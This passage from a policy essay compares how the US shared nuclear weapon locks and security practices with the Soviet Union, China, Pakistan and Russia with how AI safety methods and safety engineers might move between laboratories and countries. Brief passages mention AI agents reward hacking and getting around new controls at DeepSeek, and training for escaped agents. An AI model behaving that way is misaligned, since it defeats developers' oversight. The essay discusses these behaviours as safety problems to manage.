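| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safety and security methods | Extensive | Shared |

### Explaining a lock to the Soviet Union

President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech. Americans also explained the idea to Soviet counterparts at a Pugwash conference and at a meeting in Chicago.

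McNaughton spoke only two months after the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union had little trust in each other. But the Americans could share the idea without knowing anything about Soviet weapons or handing over a design. A Soviet engineer who knew that such a lock was possible, and why the Americans wanted one, could work out the rest.

There were later signs that the Soviet Union had adopted locks of this kind. The American explanations may have contributed, but Soviet leaders also had their own strong reason to stop military officers from using nuclear weapons without permission, so they might have built the locks anyway.

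### What China asked for and what it received

China had asked for help with locks well before 1990, when Ding's case begins. Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. According to *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help.

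Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, visited China's main weapons laboratory in 1994. His hosts were particularly interested in collaborating on weapon safety and security. Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, which he considered the best way to build trust, along with better protection of nuclear materials and some work on weapon safety. The State Department limited the joint programme to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six American agencies oversaw it, and many in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's links to Pakistan and North Korea.

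Within those limits, the laboratories did useful work on physical protection, which means keeping nuclear material from being stolen and noticing if any goes missing. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes how they prepared a demonstration held near Beijing in the summer of 1998. Scientists from both countries held workshops and then worked together on the technical specifications. China supplied the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The United States supplied sensors, an entry and alarm computer, and accounting software.

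Even a modest proposal could fail for lack of trust. The Americans suggested jointly analysing the vibrations from mining explosions in both countries, so that monitors would not mistake the explosions for nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data could reveal how powerful those tests had been.

The exchange stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee led by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American weapon designs. American officials discouraged contact, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the laboratories for several years. China never received the advanced locks from the United States.

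The suspicion of espionage had some basis. An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained classified weapon information by spying and probably used it to speed up its own designs. But a Chinese informant had revealed the leak in 1995, before the joint workshops began, so they could not have caused it. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program*, a paper from the American side, says that elaborate controls had been in place from the start. Jeremiah's panel also urged the government to weigh the potential safety benefits of scientific contacts, but Hecker says officials and Congress ignored this advice.

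Restarting the exchange was harder than starting it. In 2004 the Chinese weapons laboratory was willing to resume, but the general in charge wanted a letter stating that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration could agree to call it legal, but not beneficial. Hecker learned that the accusations had also hurt China's weapons scientists personally, because even friends and relatives had come to believe the scientists' achievements were stolen.

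American laboratories continued to work with China's civilian nuclear institutes, and before the 2008 Olympics they helped improve security at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker writes that nobody on the American side is sure how much of this work the defence complex adopted, but he also believes the collaboration greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, because the civilian institute passed on what it had learned. Without inspections of the weapons sites, outsiders have to rely on such judgements.

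### Pakistan and Russia

When Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, it had almost no history of technical cooperation with American weapons laboratories. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States worried that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. It paid for training and security equipment but did not provide advanced locks. Pakistani officials had their own doubts, including a fear that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. More joint work might have eased that fear, since engineers who help build a device can check what is in it.

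Russia and the United States had a longer history of cooperation. In the Joint Verification Experiment, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as a Cold War example, the two sides worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. The heads of the weapons laboratories began visiting each other in 1992, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. Scientists from the laboratories ran joint experiments in basic physics and improved the protection of Russian nuclear material. They then moved on to the safety and security of the weapons themselves, which the two governments had agreed in 1994 to discuss.

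Ding argues that these relationships let the engineers share complex methods without revealing sensitive designs. Prindle points to other differences between the Russian and Chinese programmes. The Russian one had far more money and responded to an urgent problem, while the Chinese one sent no money to China and was meant to lay foundations for later work. Russian laboratories in the 1990s were struggling to pay their staff, so they had another reason to cooperate.

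### Does complexity explain the pattern?

Political risk does not explain the Soviet case well, because helping Moscow was about as unpopular in 1962 as it has ever been. It explains the Chinese case better, especially after the Cox Report. Complexity also raises the political risk. An official can share a simple idea in a speech, but a complex transfer needs a budget, visits and clearances, and each gives opponents another chance to stop it.

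Proliferation law explains the Pakistani case best. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and it counts as nuclear-armed only countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, which includes China but not Pakistan. The treaty therefore doesn't explain the Chinese case well, although American officials cited it when they turned down Agnew's request. The treaty did not yet exist when Americans told the Soviet Union about the locks.

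The most serious rival explanation is that the outcomes depended on the recipient, since both successes involved Moscow. The Soviet arsenal was the one most likely to destroy American cities, and it looked even less secure after the Soviet state collapsed. The Soviet Union had also carried out 715 nuclear tests, compared with about 45 for China, so American engineers had less reason to fear teaching the Russians something about weapons. A theory that the United States helps only its most dangerous near-equal would predict all four outcomes as well as Ding's theory does.

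The Chinese case is a better comparison because the recipient stays the same. American laboratories shared physical protection with China in the same years that they withheld locks. This is what Ding would expect, but locks were also the more sensitive subject, and the State Department had approved work on protection but not on weapons. The case therefore doesn't show whether locks were withheld because they were too complex to share or because officials did not want to share them.

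According to Hecker, China's weapons scientists wanted broad cooperation and the American laboratories wanted to offer it, but Washington kept it narrow. The lack of trust between engineers was therefore partly a result of political decisions. It still mattered, because the narrow programme deprived Los Alamos of the close ties that might have led to work on weapon safety. But a government that wants to help a rival can pay for the contact that makes help possible, so Ding's explanation complements the political ones more than it replaces them.

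Four cases with one sender are not enough to settle the question. China and Russia provide a rough check, because their weapons laboratories have cooperated since about 1992. Hecker and his Los Alamos colleagues guessed in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with locks. Yet Russian publications describe a great deal of joint physics and hardly any joint work on safety or security, though some of that work may be secret. If the publications are representative, long cooperation between engineers does not produce safety work unless one side asks for it.

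The cases are also better evidence of what the United States shared than of what recipients adopted, because nuclear states rarely reveal how they secure their weapons. Ding's study can help a sender judge whether a transfer is feasible, but it is less useful for estimating how much safer the transfer would make the recipient.

### Sorting AI safety methods

We can apply the same measure to AI by asking how much of a developer's own system a method has to fit. The table lists methods roughly from simplest to most complex.

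| Method | What it has to fit | Contact needed first |
|---|---|---|
| A written risk threshold or an incident form | The developer's rules for releases and reporting | A public text and a meeting to agree on terms |
| A published test | The model, its tools and a grader | Correspondence and a trial run |
| A filter around an online service | The service's users, languages and traffic | Several rounds of comparing errors on harmless examples |
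| Filtering of training data | The data collection and the training schedule | Joint experiments on small models |
| Safeguards built into training and deployment | The training code, agent tools and computing cluster | Long joint work, staff visits and agreed limits on what each side may see |

The proposed American and Chinese notification system for AI incidents is a relatively simple form of cooperation. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that it would cover incidents that threaten national security. Officials can agree on what a notice should contain without showing each other any model. Trust becomes a problem when an incident occurs, because a government that reports it also reveals a weakness.

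A method that is simple to share, such as a file of hazardous biology questions, may still be unsafe to share. The recipient will need more help with a more complex method, but whether the sender should offer that help depends on the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe.

Filters are moderately difficult to share. After DeepSeek published the instructions for the filter it used with R1, another company could copy the basic arrangement in a few days. But that company would still have to decide how many harmless requests it was willing to block and learn how its own users phrase dangerous ones. Engineers who run a similar service could save it much of that work by explaining the mistakes they made, without disclosing any customer's messages.

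DeepSeek's controls on reward hacking are an example of complex safety technology, because they work inside its training system. A foreign laboratory with a better way of detecting reward hacking could describe the principle in a paper, but its engineers would probably need to see how DeepSeek sets tasks, scores answers and stores records to make the method work there. DeepSeek would in turn learn how the foreign laboratory's models hack rewards and how it trains its agents. Both kinds of knowledge are commercially valuable, so neither company is likely to start by sharing this kind of technology.

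*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) connects Ding's cases to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". An AI lock would have to be part of the software or hardware that runs the model. A developer could add one to an online service that it controls. On an open-weight model, users could remove any lock that existed only in software, so a lasting one would probably also need the cooperation of chip makers. An AI lock would therefore be much more complex than the lock that Americans explained to the Soviet Union.

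### Building up the contact

Laboratories that want to share a complex method later could begin by running the same harmless agent task and comparing what went wrong. They could then study one failure together on a small model that neither side sells. If both keep to the agreed limits, a few engineers could spend some weeks at the other laboratory, working on a test system that contains no customer data or unreleased model. Discussing a safeguard in the recipient's real training system would make sense only after these steps.

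American rivals are still near the start of this process with one another. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in 2026 they nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models. By mid-September, OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to its policy chief, Chris Lehane (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). These companies share a language and a legal system, and staff often move between them, so an American and a Chinese laboratory would have much more to overcome.

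Export law makes complex safety methods even harder to share. It hinders them more than simple methods because engineers need private advice on them, and giving that advice may require a licence.

In 1994 Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged many of the Chinese visits, advised Hecker not to mix the roles of scientist and official. If Hecker came as a scientist, he could deal directly with the weapons laboratory, whose director could approve scientific exchanges himself, but as an official he would have to go through the military commission above it. AI companies may have similar freedom in harmless research, and engineers could agree on a small joint experiment before ministries try to negotiate a large programme.

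Direct contact can teach visitors how a rival laboratory works, even when certain topics are forbidden. Hecker came to think that China's weapons scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than to obtain particular facts. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines, with its own graduate school and strong basic science. Visiting AI engineers could likewise learn how a rival organises experiments and decides which ideas to pursue. A laboratory that wants to share safety technology but fears helping a competitor should therefore prefer a narrow project at a neutral site to hosting visitors in its own research teams for a long time.

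The partners should also prepare for a political attack. The controls on the Chinese programme did little to protect it, because the public had never heard of them. Two AI laboratories could publish the purpose of their exchange, the subjects they exclude and an annual account of what each side gained, while keeping the technical details private. The dispute over the Chinese general's letter suggests that a written statement that both sides benefited would be easier to agree on while relations were good than after an accusation. The laboratories should also involve several people on each side, so that the exchange does not end when one supporter leaves. Hecker's programme lost its most helpful official in 1997, two years before it collapsed.

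Contact between experts can outlast official cooperation. NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, says that rivalry has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security, but specialists from both countries still met near Beijing in July 2026. Such meetings mainly help experts stay acquainted, and engineers who have only discussed a problem would still need to work on one together before trying to transfer complex safety technology.

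### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

AI researchers publish much more than weapons designers ever could. Developers in China, Europe and the United States read the same papers and build models in broadly similar ways, so they may need less personal help to adopt a method that looks complex by the nuclear standard. Tse and colleagues, for example, could draw on Western research about filtering training data without visiting the laboratories that produced it. But developers still need some direct contact, because papers tend to leave out failed attempts and the many small choices that make a method work at full scale.

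Commercial rivalry discourages laboratories from sharing safety methods. A safer agent is a better product, and AI developers compete to sell to the same businesses, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union were not competing to sell nuclear weapons to the same customers. A laboratory may therefore refuse to share a method that its government would readily let it send abroad.

AI safeguards are also less mature than coded weapon locks. An American engineer could show that a lock kept a weapon from working without the code. Few AI safeguards work that clearly, and one that succeeds on the sender's model may fail on the recipient's. The two sides would often have to finish developing the method together, which requires more contact than handing over a proven device but also gives the recipient more reason to take part. The more experienced partner does not have to be American, since DeepSeek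 has seen its own agents find ways around new controls.

A laboratory in Paris can download the open weights of Kimi K3 and test a safeguard on the model without asking Moonshot. American nuclear engineers had no such way to test a new lock on a Soviet warhead. The laboratory's engineers could publish their code, along with the settings that failed and any loss in ordinary performance. They could not test a method that starts at the beginning of training, because they could not see Moonshot's training data or computing cluster. But for refusal training and other changes made late in training, Moonshot's engineers would start with something that already worked on their own model, and could limit any private discussion to the parts that did not work.

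## Training and the movement of people

Even when a safeguard works on a developer's own model, the developer needs engineers who can tell when it stops working. It can hire people who learned to do this elsewhere or send its own staff to learn. AI researchers often move between countries, but there is little public evidence on whether their arrival changes safety practice. Two older partnerships with China, in nuclear security and virus research, provide more evidence of what training can do.

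### What people carry and what they leave behind

Suppose an engineer who ran biological misuse tests at a laboratory in San Francisco takes a job in Abu Dhabi. She knows how to find biologists who write good questions, how long a careful test takes, and which surprising scores usually come from a faulty grader. She takes this knowledge, much of it tacit, with her. She has to leave behind her old employer's test questions, monitoring software and records of successful jailbreaks, since taking them could be theft of trade secrets. If she could delay a release in San Francisco because the chief executive backed the safety team, she will need similar backing in Abu Dhabi to do the same there.

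A trainee on a two-week visit can learn to run a particular program or rehearse the response to an incident, and they go home knowing whom to call. Two weeks is too short to learn to design new tests, because that takes judgement that comes from working on many models. But the trainee returns to colleagues who already trust them, whereas a new hire has to earn that trust.

A permanent training centre can teach thousands of people and keep running after its founders leave. It is best at teaching procedures that are the same everywhere, such as recording an incident or sealing off a test environment. It can't reproduce each trainee's workplace, and an AI centre would have to rewrite its courses every few months.

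### Where AI researchers train and work

In March 2026 The Economist published an analysis of almost 4,000 researchers with papers at NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, in December 2025. It used the same method that the think tank MacroPolo had applied to the 2019 conference.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a first degree from China | 29% | About 50% |
| Share with a first degree from the United States | 20% | 12% |
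| Of those with a Chinese first degree, share who stayed in China | About a third | 68% |
| Of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree, share who had returned | 12% | 28% |

About 37% of the conference's 2025 authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. These figures probably overstate China's share of researchers, because Chinese academics often need conference papers for promotion, while many leading American researchers work at laboratories that publish little.

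Returns to China look rarer when the same people are followed over time. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. The two findings are compatible, because The Economist's conference sample includes younger, more recent graduates and people who studied outside the United States. That sample also misses researchers who join a secretive American company and stop publishing, which raises the apparent rate of return.

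Fewer people are also moving to the United States from elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study of 1.6 million technical AI workers by a Berlin think tank, found that for the first time in its data, more of them were moving from the United States to Europe than in the other direction. The share of Chinese-trained people in the American AI workforce fell from 10.6% to 7.7% between April 2024 and September 2025, and in Singapore's from 15.3% to 10.8%. Interface has no comprehensive data on China, so it cannot show how many Chinese-trained workers returned there.

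Germany had more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers in 2025, 65% more than the year before, according to Science Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*. Migration is very unlikely to explain most of that growth. The count also includes new graduates and people who changed jobs. In a small check, the language model that sorted the profiles was right about 80% of the time.

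The United Arab Emirates gained 4.4 AI professionals per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025, compared with 1.22 in the United States, according to The National's *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026). Only Luxembourg had a higher rate. Small countries tend to rank higher on rates like these, and the United States probably still gained more people in total.

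None of these migration figures separates safety researchers from other AI staff, so the nearest substitute is a count of publications. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* lists English-language articles on the subject from 2019 to 2024. Of these, 21% had an author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. China's annual output grew by 365% over the period and America's by 66%. Foreign developers can therefore find more safety researchers in China than before, but the count doesn't show how many researchers move between countries.

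### Hires who may have changed a developer's practice

Yang Zhilin, one of the ten returnees that Sheehan and Zhuang found, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and went back to China in 2023 to found Moonshot. The company later removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. As founder, Yang had authority that most returning researchers lack, but no public evidence connects the decision to what he learned at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked on making language models more capable.

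Zhou Bowen is a better candidate for someone who brought safety practice home from abroad. He worked for IBM in the United States for more than a decade before returning to China, and became director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory in 2024. That summer he argued publicly that safety should improve in step with capability. A year later the laboratory published its safety framework and tested models against it. This sequence is consistent with his time abroad having influenced the laboratory's work, but the laboratory also had a capable partner in Concordia AI, and the government had just made AI safety a policy goal. Zhou or his colleagues could say which parts came from his experience abroad.

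Government testers have also hired from developers. In its first year, Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind to senior technical posts. The institute later found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed. These hires probably helped, because people who have worked at an AI lab know where safeguards tend to fail, though dozens of others also did the testing.

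Fellowships can lead to new organisations. MATS is a 12-week programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has taken 446 fellows in four years, that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security, and that around 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field. One of these start-ups is Apollo Research. But MATS picks people who already want such careers, and many would have entered the field without it.

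A fellowship's organisers could measure its effect by drawing lots among almost equally qualified applicants. Suppose they admit 100 of 200 this way, and two years later 30 of those admitted and 22 of those turned away have started a new safety test at their employer. The fellowship would then account for about eight of the 30 new tests.

To study the effect of ordinary hiring, a researcher could record when each developer recruited people with foreign safety experience and when it introduced new tests, then compare these developers with others that hired equally able people without that experience. Researchers could collect this data from the start as ByteDance carries out its plan to recruit ten safety researchers worldwide, if the company or the recruits are willing to say what changed.

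### Nuclear trainees who came home to senior posts

Nuclear regulation is a clearer case of training that changed practice. In 1981, the United States began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator almost from scratch. Yanliang Pan writes in *The Foreign Service Journal* that by the late 1980s, Chinese specialists were spending months or years at the American regulator and national laboratories. They later took senior posts in China's civilian nuclear industry and introduced American safety and security practices there.

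These placements were long, and the trainees came home to jobs in which they could change the rules, with no established Chinese system to displace. But China also wanted American reactors, and Washington made nuclear trade depend on Chinese commitments not to spread nuclear weapons. The trade terms can explain why China accepted those commitments, but they explain less well why its regulators adopted particular American methods. The training probably mattered more to that choice.

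### The nuclear security centre near Beijing

The two countries later built a permanent training centre for nuclear security, which means protecting nuclear material from theft and sabotage rather than preventing reactor accidents. At an international summit in 2010, China promised to create the centre, and the American and Chinese nuclear agencies signed a memorandum on it in January 2011.

China's State Nuclear Security Technology Center was responsible for building, running and maintaining the site, and hired its own staff to develop and teach the courses, according to an abstract by D'Onofrio of the US National Nuclear Security Administration and her co-authors. American laboratories advised on the design. In *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, Pregenzer (2011), who worked at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote that the planned test facilities were based largely on Sandia's.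 *US to Provide Support For Chinese Nuclear Security Training Center*, published by iHLS, reports that Sandia's team also helped with the curriculum and with the protection system for a mock plant where trainees practise guarding nuclear material.

The centre opened on 18 March 2016. Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, lists its subjects as testing security equipment, detecting intruders, training armed response teams and stopping smugglers. More than 3,000 people had completed its courses by early 2020, including 800 from abroad, according to IAEA's *China's Nuclear Security Technology Centre Supports International Training Efforts*. Most trainees were therefore Chinese staff from nuclear plants and law enforcement agencies, but the centre also trained people from other countries in the region.

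Attendance doesn't show that any plant became harder to steal from. The best public evidence of an effect is a review by international experts, the first of its kind in China, which credited the centre with strengthening the country's nuclear security. But Electricity Forum's *International Atomic Energy Agency agency commends China's nuclear security* relies on the Chinese authority's account of that review. Results from surprise exercises at plants before and after their guards took the course would be more persuasive.

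The operator also inspects nuclear sites, helps to write national standards and gives technical support for licensing, according to its own *SNSTC's Practice in Training and Human Capacity Building*. This gives it an unusual advantage, because its inspectors can check whether a plant uses what its guards learned, and its teachers can add the faults that inspectors find to the next course. An AI training centre would need a connection to a testing body to do the same.

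A smaller programme at Stanford University, which ran alongside the centre, held six workshops in Beijing for Chinese and American nuclear specialists between 2014 and 2019. In one, young professionals from both countries worked out how terrorists with different abilities might obtain and spread radioactive material in a fictional country. In the next, they tested which arrangements of detectors would catch the terrorists. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, explain that working on threats and requirements, rather than on equipment, largely avoided worries about technology transfer. They acknowledge that the success of such programmes is hard to measure.

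The pandemic halted the Stanford exchanges in early 2020. The United States had already restricted civilian nuclear exports to China in 2018, and official cooperation on nuclear security later broke down too. But the Chinese operator owned the building and employed the teachers, so the centre could stay open without American officials.

The centre also hosted the unofficial talks of July 2026, which NTI organised with the operator and a Chinese arms control association. The participants discussed using AI to detect intruders and track nuclear material, and agreed that people should remain involved in every decision AI supports at a nuclear site. They also discussed how to protect small modular reactors. The centre could develop new courses on subjects like these.

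### The French-Chinese laboratory in Wuhan

France and China agreed in 2004, after the SARS epidemic, to cooperate on emerging infectious diseases. France would help China build a laboratory in Wuhan at biosafety level 4, the strictest level of containment, with a laboratory in Lyon as the model. Some French security officials opposed the project because they feared China could use the laboratory for military purposes. Construction finished in 2015, Chinese assessors accredited the laboratory in January 2017, and it began full operation about a year later.

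Much of the planned training took place. *Nature* reported in February 2017 that many of the Wuhan staff had been training in Lyon. By 2019 the laboratory had its own course for users, which its staff described in *Emerging Infectious Diseases*.

The joint staffing largely failed. In 2017 France planned to send about 50 researchers to Wuhan over five years. Radio France reported in 2020 that they never went and that the committee overseeing the partnership had stopped meeting. Instead of the planned exchange of working scientists, the partnership mainly provided a building design and an initial course.

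The public evidence on biosafety practice at the Wuhan laboratory is mostly about staffing. In January 2018, American diplomats who had visited reported that the laboratory's own researchers described a serious shortage of trained technicians and investigators. In 2019 Yuan Zhiming, the laboratory's director, reviewed high-level biosafety laboratories across China. He found that most lacked specialised biosafety managers and engineers, and that some relied on part-time researchers, which made it harder to notice faults early. He also warned that many had too little money for maintenance. Neither document is an inspection of day-to-day work at the Wuhan laboratory.

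French colleagues working in Wuhan might have noticed bad habits, trained replacements when people left and passed on new methods from Lyon. But they could not have provided the missing posts for Chinese staff or the missing maintenance budget. An AI developer would have a similar problem if it sent one engineer on an excellent course and then added safety work to their full-time job.

### Visas, contracts and fear of prosecution

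Anyone planning a placement in the United States has to allow for the chance that the trainee won't be admitted. In September 2025 the US government added a $100,000 fee to visas for skilled foreign workers. According to Interface, arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% in a year and those of Chinese students by 26%. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document researchers' ties to China.

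Some researchers who do get into the United States fear prosecution. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that was meant to keep knowledge in the country. The department charged a number of academics, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey cited by Sheehan and Zhuang, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the government had racially profiled them. Interface reports that the campaign increased departures of scientists of Chinese descent by 75%, which would mean that it helped send experienced people to China.

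The security concerns have some basis. Pan notes that the Justice Department accused Chinese hackers of entering the systems of Westinghouse, an American reactor company, while the company was negotiating a legal technology transfer. A written list of what a visitor may see protects both the host and the visitor, who can later show that they stayed within it.

Employers also limit what engineers can share and where they can work or travel. Confidentiality agreements cover most of what a safety engineer learns about unreleased models. California generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor, but Chinese law allows such restrictions for up to two years. In 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted some employees' foreign travel by holding their passports. A foreign institute may therefore find it easier to send a teacher to Hangzhou, or to meet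 in Singapore, than to invite a Chinese engineer to London. Foreign staff already at a company can also lose access, as the American order covering Anthropic's foreign employees showed in June 2026.

### The same people carry capability knowledge

A researcher who learns to test models also learns to improve them. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published an analysis by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. The 80 who had worked or studied at an American institution were the most cited, and most were in China by the time of the analysis. An American official could reasonably conclude that placements train competitors.

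In the same analysis, however, more than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers the researchers could trace had never had an affiliation outside China. If the United States had admitted none of them, DeepSeek would have lost valuable people but could still have recruited most of its staff. Knowledge also moves from China to the United States. About 35% of the NeurIPS authors at American institutions have a first degree from China, so American developers would lose heavily if both countries closed their borders to researchers.

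The risk depends on what the trainee does. Someone who spends a year in a laboratory's main research team will learn how it trains its best models. Someone who spends a month learning to run published tests, question a grader's scores and respond to an escaped agent will learn much less that helps a competitor. Teaching elicitation techniques carries a risk between these two. A host worried about passing on capabilities should leave unpublished techniques out of the course and use open-weight models that the trainee could download at home.

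This makes the training safer but less valuable. The engineer in Abu Dhabi was useful because she had seen real releases, including the ones that went wrong. A host could pass on some of that experience by writing up old cases, with details of the model removed, and asking trainees whether they would have released the model.

### Whom to train, for how long, and what they need afterwards

A programme should choose the employer before the individual, because a talented young researcher with no job to return to may stay abroad or have no effect on safety practice at home. Among the DeepSeek authors who had worked in several countries, time spent in the United States did not predict whether they stayed. Shorter placements would therefore not by themselves bring people home, but a written offer of a safety post might.

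Training two people from the same developer is also better than training one. An engineer can learn to run the tests, while a manager who helps decide on releases can learn what the results mean and when to delay one. The manager may need only a week of training. If either leaves the company, the other can train a successor.

How long training should last depends on the skill. An engineer can learn to install a testing program and run it on a familiar model in a few days. Learning to design tests probably takes three months or more, about as long as a MATS fellowship, because trainees need time to make mistakes and try again. Learning to run a whole safety programme may take a year in a working team, as it did for some of the Chinese nuclear specialists. Few developers would let a foreign competitor's employee stay that long, so a public institute or university is a more likely host.

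MATS gives each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks, plus housing and travel. At those rates, stipends and computing for ten fellows cost $270,000. An organiser with that amount might do better to train six fellows and spend the remaining $108,000 on their first year back home, at $18,000 each. That would pay for computing time, a return visit by the instructor and a reserve for outside specialists.

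Before the course starts, the developer should agree to give the trainee protected working time, access to a model before its release, and a named executive who must answer the trainee's report in writing. The trainee should go home with a test that already runs on the developer's machines and a date for its first use. Six months later, the instructor can ask whether the developer ran the test before its last release and what the executive did with the result.
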